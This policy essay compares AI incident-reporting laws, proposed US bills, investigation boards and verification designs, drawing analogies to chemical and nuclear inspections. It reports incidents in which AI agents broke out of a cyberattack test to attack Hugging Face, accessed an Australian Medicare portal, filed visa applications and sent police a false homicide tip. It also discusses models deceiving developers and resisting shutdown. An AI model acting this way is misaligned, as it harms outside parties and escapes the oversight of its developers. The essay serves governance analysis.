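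California's definition is narrower than most people would expect from the phrase "critical safety incident". It covers:

- a theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
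- a model's deception of its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The final version of New York's law follows California's closely but gives companies less time.

Both states sensibly chose existing agencies to receive reports. California's emergency office runs a warning centre around the clock, and New York's financial regulator already requires banks to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. But neither agency specialises in AI models, so each will need experts to interpret the reports. The AI Office is the only specialist AI body in the table that receives reports, and it has few technical staff available.

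The Force issued its demand in October after Anthropic disclosed several actions its test models had taken without instruction. One model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The Force described reporting and repairing harm as a national security duty but specified no penalty and no way to check compliance, as UA.News noted in *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

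A task force cannot create a legal duty by issuing a statement. Its leaders can still put pressure on a company through export controls, government contracts or an investigation, so a developer would be unwise to ignore them. Clayton, the Force's chair, described mandatory reporting as still under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

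The AI Incident Reporting Act is one of several proposals in Congress. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would designate the models covered, and their developers would have to report, among other things, a model's attempts to resist shutdown, stolen weights, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful ones. Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill also includes a $2 million penalty, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026).

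This bill would do the most to make the US center a place for incident reports, because reports would go to the Commerce Secretary, who could pass the work to the center. Four weeks later, Moran co-sponsored Democratic Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would send reports to DHS instead. That bill has a different deadline and covers different systems. It applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress passed both bills, a developer might have to file two reports on one incident.

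The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would also require frontier developers to report safety incidents. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, whose June draft already included such a requirement, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the bill, as introduced, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

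Trahan has since been rewriting it to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the prospects for her version, but the president may not sign it. Until Congress acts, a developer's clearest reporting duties in the United States will come from state law.

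### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test that prompted its models to carry out advanced cyberattacks. Agents built on an unreleased model broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

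The other incident began in June, when OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The next table applies each rule to both incidents as though the rule had been in force at the time. For the portal, the table gives the latest possible date, assuming OpenAI learned of the access on 31 August.

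| Rule | Hugging Face, known on 20 July | Medicare portal, known in August |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | AI Office by 25 July, if the rules cover an unreleased model | Unclear, since the portal was outside the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Washington and Hugging Face at once | Washington and the Australian agency at once |
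| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce by 27 July, if it had designated the model | Commerce by 7 September, on the same condition |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | DHS by 15 September, if outside testing and in a system offered to others |

The state laws probably would not have required a report of either incident, because neither is known to have injured anyone or caused damage on the scale the laws require. The Hugging Face agents arguably evaded their developer's controls, but California's definition also requires that they deceive the developer and materially increase a catastrophic risk. A company's lawyers could also argue against reporting on the grounds that the test was designed to provoke attacks.

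Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the bill would not have required a report of this attack. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the model was not being offered to anyone. The exclusion makes sense because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests every day and DHS does not need a report each time. But it should not cover tests that affect someone else's computer.

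No deadline would have sped up the Hugging Face disclosure by much, because OpenAI went public within a day of finding the cause. The Medicare notice came 10 to 40 days after OpenAI learned of the access, depending on when in August that was. It would have missed a seven-day deadline in any case, and would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the access on 26 August or later.

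Even a report made on time might not have reached Australia. Under the two American bills, it would have gone to the US government, and the published descriptions mention no duty to tell a foreign government. Australian privacy law requires an organisation that holds personal data to report a serious breach, but the organisation has to notice the breach first. Of the rules in the table, only the Force's demand clearly extends to the people affected, and it is not legally binding. A provision like the nuclear convention's would close this gap by requiring the US government to warn the affected country.

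Much of the delay also came before the companies discovered the incidents, when a reporting deadline would not yet have started. OpenAI took at least a month to discover the Medicare access. Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not detect it until late September, according to Hoefer's account. It told the police in early October. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company no incentive to look harder. The FAA's rule is better in this respect, because its ten days run from when a pilot knew or *should have known* of a violation.

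Victims and employees could help shorten the delay, as newspapers and foreign doctors do for WHO. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI understood it. An office that took reports from both victims and developers could match a victim's description with a developer's logs. The AI Office's new channel for complaints and whistleblowers is the start of such a system. In the United States, a bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been in a House committee without a vote since May 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast.

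### Trust and enforcement

A good incident report records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards did not work. Hoefer points out that the same details could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew. Company lawyers will therefore want to shorten the report.

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA increases both the value and the legal risk of reports. The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, find the root cause and write an after-action report. They also invite companies to share control near-misses, which are events that did not become incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Near-misses are the easiest events to keep quiet about because no victim will complain.

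Clayton's comments show how hard it is to seek candour from companies while also wanting to punish them. In the same interview, he called for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies and said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the Force said in its statement that it expects companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement. A company that reads both statements will probably consult its lawyers before contacting the Force.

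Confidentiality can help somewhat. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency office is to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Moran's bill protects sensitive information and allows companies to file a short first report and add details later. But the bill also lets Commerce share reports with law enforcement where appropriate, so it mainly protects companies from publicity. A federal promise of leniency would not stop a state attorney general or an injured customer from suing, unless Congress also barred those suits.

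A strong argument against giving companies much protection is that people harmed by a model need to know what happened, and a company should not be able to avoid liability by filing a form. Protection should stop where it does in the aviation rules, which cover reports of honest mistakes but exclude accidents and crimes. For AI, companies would have a legal duty to report incidents that harm outsiders, with penalties for failing to do so, and a separate confidential channel for reporting near-misses. The duty would cover the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents, while the confidential channel would cover a model that tried to leave its test environment and failed.

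The US center would be a natural recipient of those near-miss reports because it has technical staff, long-standing relations with developers and no power to fine them. But NASA's promise of confidentiality is credible partly because the FAA has agreed not to ask for the reporters' names. The center's staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the Force that oversees the new federal reporting system includes the head of the Federal Trade Commission. Developers would need a written rule, preferably in law, on who may see their reports and what those people may do with them.

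In Britain, no general law requires frontier developers to report incidents to the AI Security Institute, but the institute could receive near-miss reports under its existing agreements. The new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate rogue agents, could handle incidents that have victims. The two kinds of report would then be kept in separate offices, as long as ministers did not let the unit search the institute's files.

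### Separate investigation boards

An office that receives incident reports may learn that an incident happened without learning why. It may also be a poor judge of the government's own mistakes, for example if it had tested the model beforehand and missed the problem. Two bills in Congress would assign major investigations to a separate board.

Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board could not regulate, and its findings would not assign civil or criminal liability. It would need a majority vote to open a case and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, according to ExecutiveGov.

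Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, has proposed an independent five-member board that could subpoena evidence. It would publish its findings and recommendations after each investigation. ExecutiveGov reported that it would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near-misses.

Markey's board would be better equipped to investigate a company that did not want to cooperate. The old Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel evidence, and the administration dismissed all its members in a day. Markey's proposal would give the new board the power to compel evidence, and the board's independence might help protect its members if Congress made them hard to dismiss. A board inside CISA would be quicker to set up because it could share CISA's offices and staff, but CISA is short of staff. That board would also find it awkward to investigate an incident in which CISA had ignored a warning.

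A company might hesitate to report a near miss to a board that could later subpoena its internal emails. Anonymity helps, but less in an industry with so few companies. In aviation, NASA takes confidential reports and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents.

Both bills also focus on cybersecurity. The attack on Hugging Face would fit either board's remit fairly well, and the Medicare access probably would too. A false homicide tip to the police is harder to fit in because it involved no break-in. If Congress wants the boards to investigate what AI agents do, it should name control incidents explicitly, as the October guidance does.

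### A channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with the next exchange due by November.

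The channel could be useful even if the two governments never share much about their models. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the US government had done it deliberately. An early message that the agent was out of control, with technical details to help stop it, could prevent a dangerous response. The United States has reason to want the same warning about a Chinese agent.

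But each government would have to admit a failure to its main rival. Fear for a country's image already affects how quickly health offices notify WHO, which is a far less threatening recipient. The rival might also doubt the message, since a government that had ordered an attack could blame it on a runaway agent. To be believed, the sender might have to share logs that reveal how the model works, which neither country's security service would like.

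The channel also needs a contact on each side who can get answers from the companies. In Washington, the Force, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA all have some claim to that role, while China's AI safety body is a network of institutes that no ministry backs. The two governments could start by agreeing which events require a message and by testing the channel without warning, as the UN does with its cyber directory. Even a working channel will be of little use if the American contact learns of an incident as late as Australia did in September.

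## Whether these bodies can carry out verification

An incident report is a developer's own account of what went wrong, and the office that receives it often cannot check it. Verification means that someone other than the developer or state concerned checks whether a claim is true or a commitment has been kept. People use the word for three jobs, which require different staff and powers.

The most familiar kind of verification is testing a claim about a model. For example, a developer might claim that its model won't help a novice make a nerve agent, and testers with a copy of the model would try to disprove the claim. They need expertise, computing power and the right version of the model.

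Auditing safety procedures means checking the company that made the model. A developer may promise to release nothing without a safety committee's approval. An auditor checks whether it kept that promise by reading the committee's minutes and interviewing staff. A company that ignores its own rules can still produce a model that passes its tests, so one model's good results are weak evidence about the next model.

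The hardest verification task for these bodies is proving to other states that their own country keeps its commitments. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, neither would accept the word of the other's AI institute, however good its scientists, because the institute works for the government that made the promise.

UK AISI and the US center test models. The AI Office can also demand documents, which is a first step toward auditing. No AI body has to assure other states that its country is complying with limits on frontier AI, because no international agreement yet sets such limits. In the chemical and nuclear fields, national bodies have helped provide that assurance for decades, always alongside an international inspectorate.

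### Chemical weapons: declarations and inspections

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires each member to apply the treaty's bans to people and companies on its territory. Each member must also name a national authority to deal with other members and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate.

The United States splits the work. The State Department is the national authority and speaks to the OPCW, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security deals with companies. Take a plant that uses thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and dyes that can also make mustard gas:

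1. The plant's managers check their records. If they used more than a tonne of the chemical in any of the past three years, or expect to next year, they must declare it.
2. They send the declaration to the bureau, which reviews it and passes it to the State Department. The State Department sends the national declaration to the OPCW.
3. The OPCW chooses which plants to inspect. For a plant of this type, it must tell the US government at least 48 hours before its team arrives.
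4. Commerce officials prepare the company, meet the inspectors and stay with them during the visit. They help to settle disputes over what the inspectors may see and to protect trade secrets.
5. The inspectors spend up to 96 hours comparing the plant's equipment and records with the declaration and looking for signs of banned chemicals. They then report to the OPCW, and the government can comment.

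Commerce can help the company because it does not decide whether the declaration was true. If a company refuses entry, the government can still ask a court for a warrant, and a company that fails to file or keep records can face fines.

These powers took time to establish. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and companies sent their first declarations in 2000. The United States was one of the treaty's main sponsors, but for three years it could not meet its duty to declare its industry.

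Other members have been slower. By about 2020, almost all of the 193 members had named a national authority, but only about 120 had laws covering everything the OPCW considers essential, and about 35 had no relevant laws. An authority without such a law can ask a chemical company for its figures but cannot require the company to provide them. Most AI institutes are in the same position today.

The OPCW inspects only a sample of the roughly 5,000 chemical industry sites that members had declared, carrying out 241 inspections in a normal year before the pandemic. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another country, but none has ever done so. The American implementing law lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds. A president would have more reason to use a similar clause for AI, because developers now do classified work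 for the government.

In Syria, the government making the declaration was itself breaking the rules. It joined the convention in 2013, named a national authority and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. OPCW staff kept finding gaps in the declaration for years, and Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. In 2025, after the government had fallen, the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have links to the weapons programme, far more than Syria had declared.

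### Nuclear material: checking the books

Nuclear safeguards depend on accounting for nuclear material, and the IAEA's standard agreement with non-nuclear-weapon states requires each government to keep a national system of accounts. The operator of a plant measures the material that enters and leaves and reports it to the national body, which sends regular reports to the IAEA. About once a year, the operator also measures all the material on site. IAEA inspectors compare the plant's books with the government's reports, measure some of the material themselves, and check the seals and cameras they have installed.

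The central sum is a balance:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Imagine a plant that makes plutonium fuel. It starts the year with 400 kg, receives 1,200 kg, ships 1,150 kg and has 447 kg at the end:

400 + 1,200 − 1,150 − 447 = 3 kg

Three kilograms are missing on paper, but no scale or chemical analysis is perfect. Suppose the standard error, the typical size of a measurement mistake, is 1 kg for each of the two stocks and 2 kg each for receipts and shipments. If the mistakes are independent, the error in the balance is:

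√(1² + 2² + 2² + 1²) = √10 ≈ 3.2 kg

The missing 3 kg are thus well within what honest mistakes would produce. But at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true loss could be anywhere from about −3 kg to 9 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If inspectors raised an alarm only when the gap exceeded twice the error, or 6.3 kg, they would miss a theft of 8 kg about three times in ten. With a lower threshold, they would catch more thefts but also wrongly accuse more honest plants, so the IAEA uses seals and cameras as well as these calculations.

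Real gaps can be much larger. In 2003 Japan's government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had 206 kg less plutonium than expected from its records after 25 years of operation, a gap of about 3 per cent. Officials later cut the figure to 59 kg by correcting their estimates of how much plutonium had gone into waste and how much had decayed, and nobody has shown that any was stolen.

A foreign government would have had little reason to believe Japan's explanation without IAEA inspectors on the site. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA therefore verifies the national body's findings with its own measurements. A competent national body can reduce the number of inspections a country needs, but it cannot remove the need for inspectors. In deciding how many inspections are needed, the IAEA considers, among other things, whether the national body is functionally independent of the plants.

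Accounts also cover only what a government declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's declared material was in order, but its scientists were working on enriching uranium at sites it had not declared to the IAEA. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Many states have since signed it.

### What an AI inspector could count

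Chips are the closest thing in AI to nuclear material. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. A national body could keep accounts for each data centre by taking the number of chips at the start of the year, adding deliveries, and subtracting sales, scrap and the number left at the end. Counting chips avoids the measurement error involved in accounting for nuclear material, and inspectors could check serial numbers.

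The United States already has trouble tracking the chips it wants to control. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling. The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, about a year after handing the case to the Justice Department. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, but a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, so Commerce had to issue a rule a week before it blacklisted Megaspeed.

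Inspectors would therefore want to account for all the computing a developer does. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running on average at 40 per cent of full speed, performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. A developer could declare how many of these went on each training run and how many on serving customers, and inspectors could check whether any were unaccounted for. But if they knew the average speed only to within 10 per cent, their margin of error would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Under a leading bill in Congress, any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model, so inspectors could miss an entire frontier training run. Better meters on the chips would help, as would limits on the number of chips outside inspected sites.

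Inspectors could also repeat a test of a model. They would need to confirm that the copy they tested was the one customers use, which they could do by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights. Inspectors can check security controls by looking at who has access to the weights, reading the logs and trying to break in, but this only shows how secure the weights are at the time of the inspection, and a company can relax its controls afterwards.

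A newer measure is how much AI research a developer's own models do. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, by Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would let federal evaluators ask companies for figures on this, including estimates of how much of the work no human reviewed. Harrigan's office said participation in the evaluations would stay voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. A company that objected to these requests could therefore decline to be tested.

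The comparison with nuclear accounting fails most seriously for the model itself, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. An inventory check that would detect missing plutonium would not detect this theft. Better training methods also let developers do more with the same chips, whereas 8 kg of plutonium will be roughly as dangerous in ten years as it is now. Finally, an inspector may learn how a company trains its models, and that knowledge may be the most valuable thing the company owns.

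Researchers are looking for ways round these problems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check one another. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. The paper acknowledges that engineers have not yet built or seriously tested many of the devices. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections of data centres can often stand in for missing technology. That makes an agreement possible sooner, but states would have to let foreign inspectors in.

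*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is more ambitious. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and tracks AI chips to enforce the cap. According to the paper, the political will for this does not yet exist.

These papers discuss hardware more than government offices, but they leave a national body the familiar work of registering data centres, collecting companies' records, letting inspectors in and prosecuting anyone who hides chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security is better placed than the US center to do most of this, because it already controls chip exports and hosts chemical inspectors. The center could advise on which tests and measurements to trust.

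Even that advice would need Chinese counterparts who accept the same methods. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would let AI companies, universities and think tanks work with those counterparts on shared tests and verification methods, Saxena reported in September. This would be useful preparation, because the two governments would need years to agree on how to measure a training run, much longer than it takes to sign an agreement.

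### Four designs for checking developers

Domestically, the main choices are who examines the companies and what happens if the examiners find something wrong. Four designs are in use or before Congress.

| Design | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government testing | What each company agrees to | Strong in Britain, stretched in the United States | No money from companies, but needs their consent | None |
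| American AI Security Act | Compulsory before release | The NSA's, strongest on cyberattacks | Independent of companies, part of the executive | Release depends on following NSA recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory, including internal records | Depends on a young market | Licensed, but each developer hires its own verifier | Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency |
| White House Accord | What the company gives its auditor | Depends on whom the company hires | The company chooses | None outside the company |

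#### Government testing

Voluntary testing by government offices has produced the best public evidence so far about unreleased models, most of it from Britain. Its obvious flaw is that a company can skip testing when it matters, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The best counterargument is that large developers have a reason to take part because they still want government customers, though this won't persuade a developer that expects its model to fail.

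Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee from January, has proposed a process led by NIST to test and verify AI models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). His plan would at least give the testing a legal basis.

#### Compulsory review by the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would make the voluntary government access in Executive Order 14409 mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first releasing the model or deploying a substantially changed version. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA.

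The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, MeriTalk reported. Gottheimer argues that a government agency should do the testing because outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances.

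Gottheimer is probably right about clearances. But a review tied to release comes late for a model that is already dangerous when used inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on an unreleased model, which its developer might not have sent to the NSA until months later. Gottheimer could fairly answer that release exposes far more people and that an agency with limited staff should start there. His bill would still need a companion bill to cover internal use.

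The deadline is harder to judge. Without one, the NSA could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing, but a deadline could let a dangerous model through if the agency is too short-staffed to finish its review in time. Congress could reduce both risks by requiring the NSA to report every review it failed to finish. The agency's conclusions would presumably stay classified, so Congress would need these reports to know whether the reviews were real.

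#### Licensed private verifiers

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It would create a market of private inspectors, called "independent verification organisations", licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The June draft had given the licensing job to the US center, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, does not mention the center.

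The bill separates two kinds of checking. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A very large one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed verifier, whose job is to say whether the framework is good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out how this would work:

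1. A would-be verifier submits a plan with its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The Under Secretary grants a licence only after finding that the plan is adequate and the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer gives its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those for models it uses only internally. The verifier must report any material limit on what it could see.
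3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any problems. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. Renewal would require a new finding. A developer that broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for most other violations.

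Sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time is a good feature, because the developer cannot ask for a softer draft first. The access is also much deeper than under any voluntary agreement. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far and likes that it licenses verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law. OpenAI has also backed compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

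The main worry is that each developer would hire its own verifier. A strict firm could lose its client to a more lenient one, as critics said of accountants and credit-rating agencies after past financial scandals. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model and calls it a "competitive market" (Fathom 2026), says that verifiers will be accountable for real-world outcomes because the government can revoke the licence of one whose work proves inadequate. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so accountability depends almost entirely on the threat of losing the licence. Catastrophes are rare, and a careless verifier could keep its licence for years because nothing went wrong.

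The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the industry was still independent. These safeguards can work if someone uses them. It would be safer for the Under Secretary to assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a fee on the industry.

The standard itself is also difficult to verify, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An inspector can check whether a door was locked, but weighing medical discoveries against a small chance of mass death is a political judgement on which two honest verifiers could disagree completely. Their conclusions would be easier to defend if they reported what they found and left that judgement to the Secretary.

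The government would also learn much more than it could act on. The LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* makes this criticism. Fathom, which supports the bill, also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A company could be fined for withholding records, but nothing comparable would force it to repair a weakness that its verifier had found. The sponsors seem to have wanted to keep officials from running the companies' safety programmes. A middle course would be to let the Under Secretary order specific repairs that a verifier had recommended twice.

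The Under Secretary could raise the act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but could not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the act, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

The scheme would take perhaps 18 months or more to start. The licensing rules would be due 180 days after the bill became law, and very large developers would have at least a year to comply after the first suitable verifier got its licence. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. That condition is reasonable given the delay.

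Trahan's November revision would meet part of it by overriding only weaker state laws. Developers would also have to disclose, and let auditors check, any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to create its own successors without much human work. Auditors may find this the hardest part of the job, and an outside check could be most valuable here, because the company's own staff might not know exactly what the models did.

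#### Auditors under the White House Accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for developers to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board to receive the reports. The accord has no legal weight (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*), though the president called it "morally binding".

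According to CNA (2026), officials met the companies on 3 December and announced dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim" to convene their board committees to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than most promises of its kind. In early January anyone can ask whether each company has an auditor and who it is. But a company could meet both deadlines with an auditor that sees very little. Kumari noted in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The auditors' reports go to the board, and the four commitments do not require a company to show them to the government or the public.

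The accord's defenders can say that it will produce audits within months, while any law would take years, and that its text allows its measures to be made law later. Speed has some value, given the number of incidents in 2026. The accord also changed the administration's position on outside evaluators. Eastland reported that officials had earlier distrusted them because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Companies may now be tempted to avoid evaluators with those ties, who include some of the most experienced.

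The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warned in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that this could raise antitrust problems, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The firm also noted that California passed laws in October creating a process to validate AI auditors. California may therefore check the qualifications of auditors that the White House asked companies to hire.

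Models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*), which is a practical problem for all the designs that rely on outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. If auditors under the accord stated which level they had reached, readers would know how much to rely on a clean report.

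### Judging companies whose goodwill an office needs

An office that depends on companies for access can run useful tests. The British and American testers have found flaws, and companies have fixed some of them. Both sides want the testing to go well, since a developer would much rather have a friendly tester find a flaw than a criminal.

An office that says a model is unsafe may not be shown the next one, so readers should take an unfavourable report from it very seriously. A favourable report is weaker evidence, because an office too anxious to keep the company's cooperation would publish one too. Outsiders cannot tell whether a favourable report reflects the model's safety or the office's anxiety. The office may not be able to tell either, since its staff choose what to test and how thoroughly.

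Private auditors have the same problem, except that they depend on companies for fees rather than access. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late without independent verification and records made at the time of the decisions. Such records would also help a voluntary office, because a tester who arrives after release could see what the company knew beforehand, even if nobody from the government was present when the decisions were made.

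Other changes would make a voluntary office's findings easier to trust. The office could publish a list of the models it asked to test but did not receive, and agree in advance with each company on what the office will publish, so that they don't have to negotiate after a bad result. A second office, which has legal powers and does not depend on companies' goodwill, could decide what to do about the findings.

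Chemical inspections already divide the work in roughly this way. Commerce officials can help plant managers with the paperwork because the OPCW's inspectors draw their own conclusions. The US center and UK AISI have no equivalent inspectors to rely on, so when either reports that a model is safe enough, usually nobody with equal access can contradict it.
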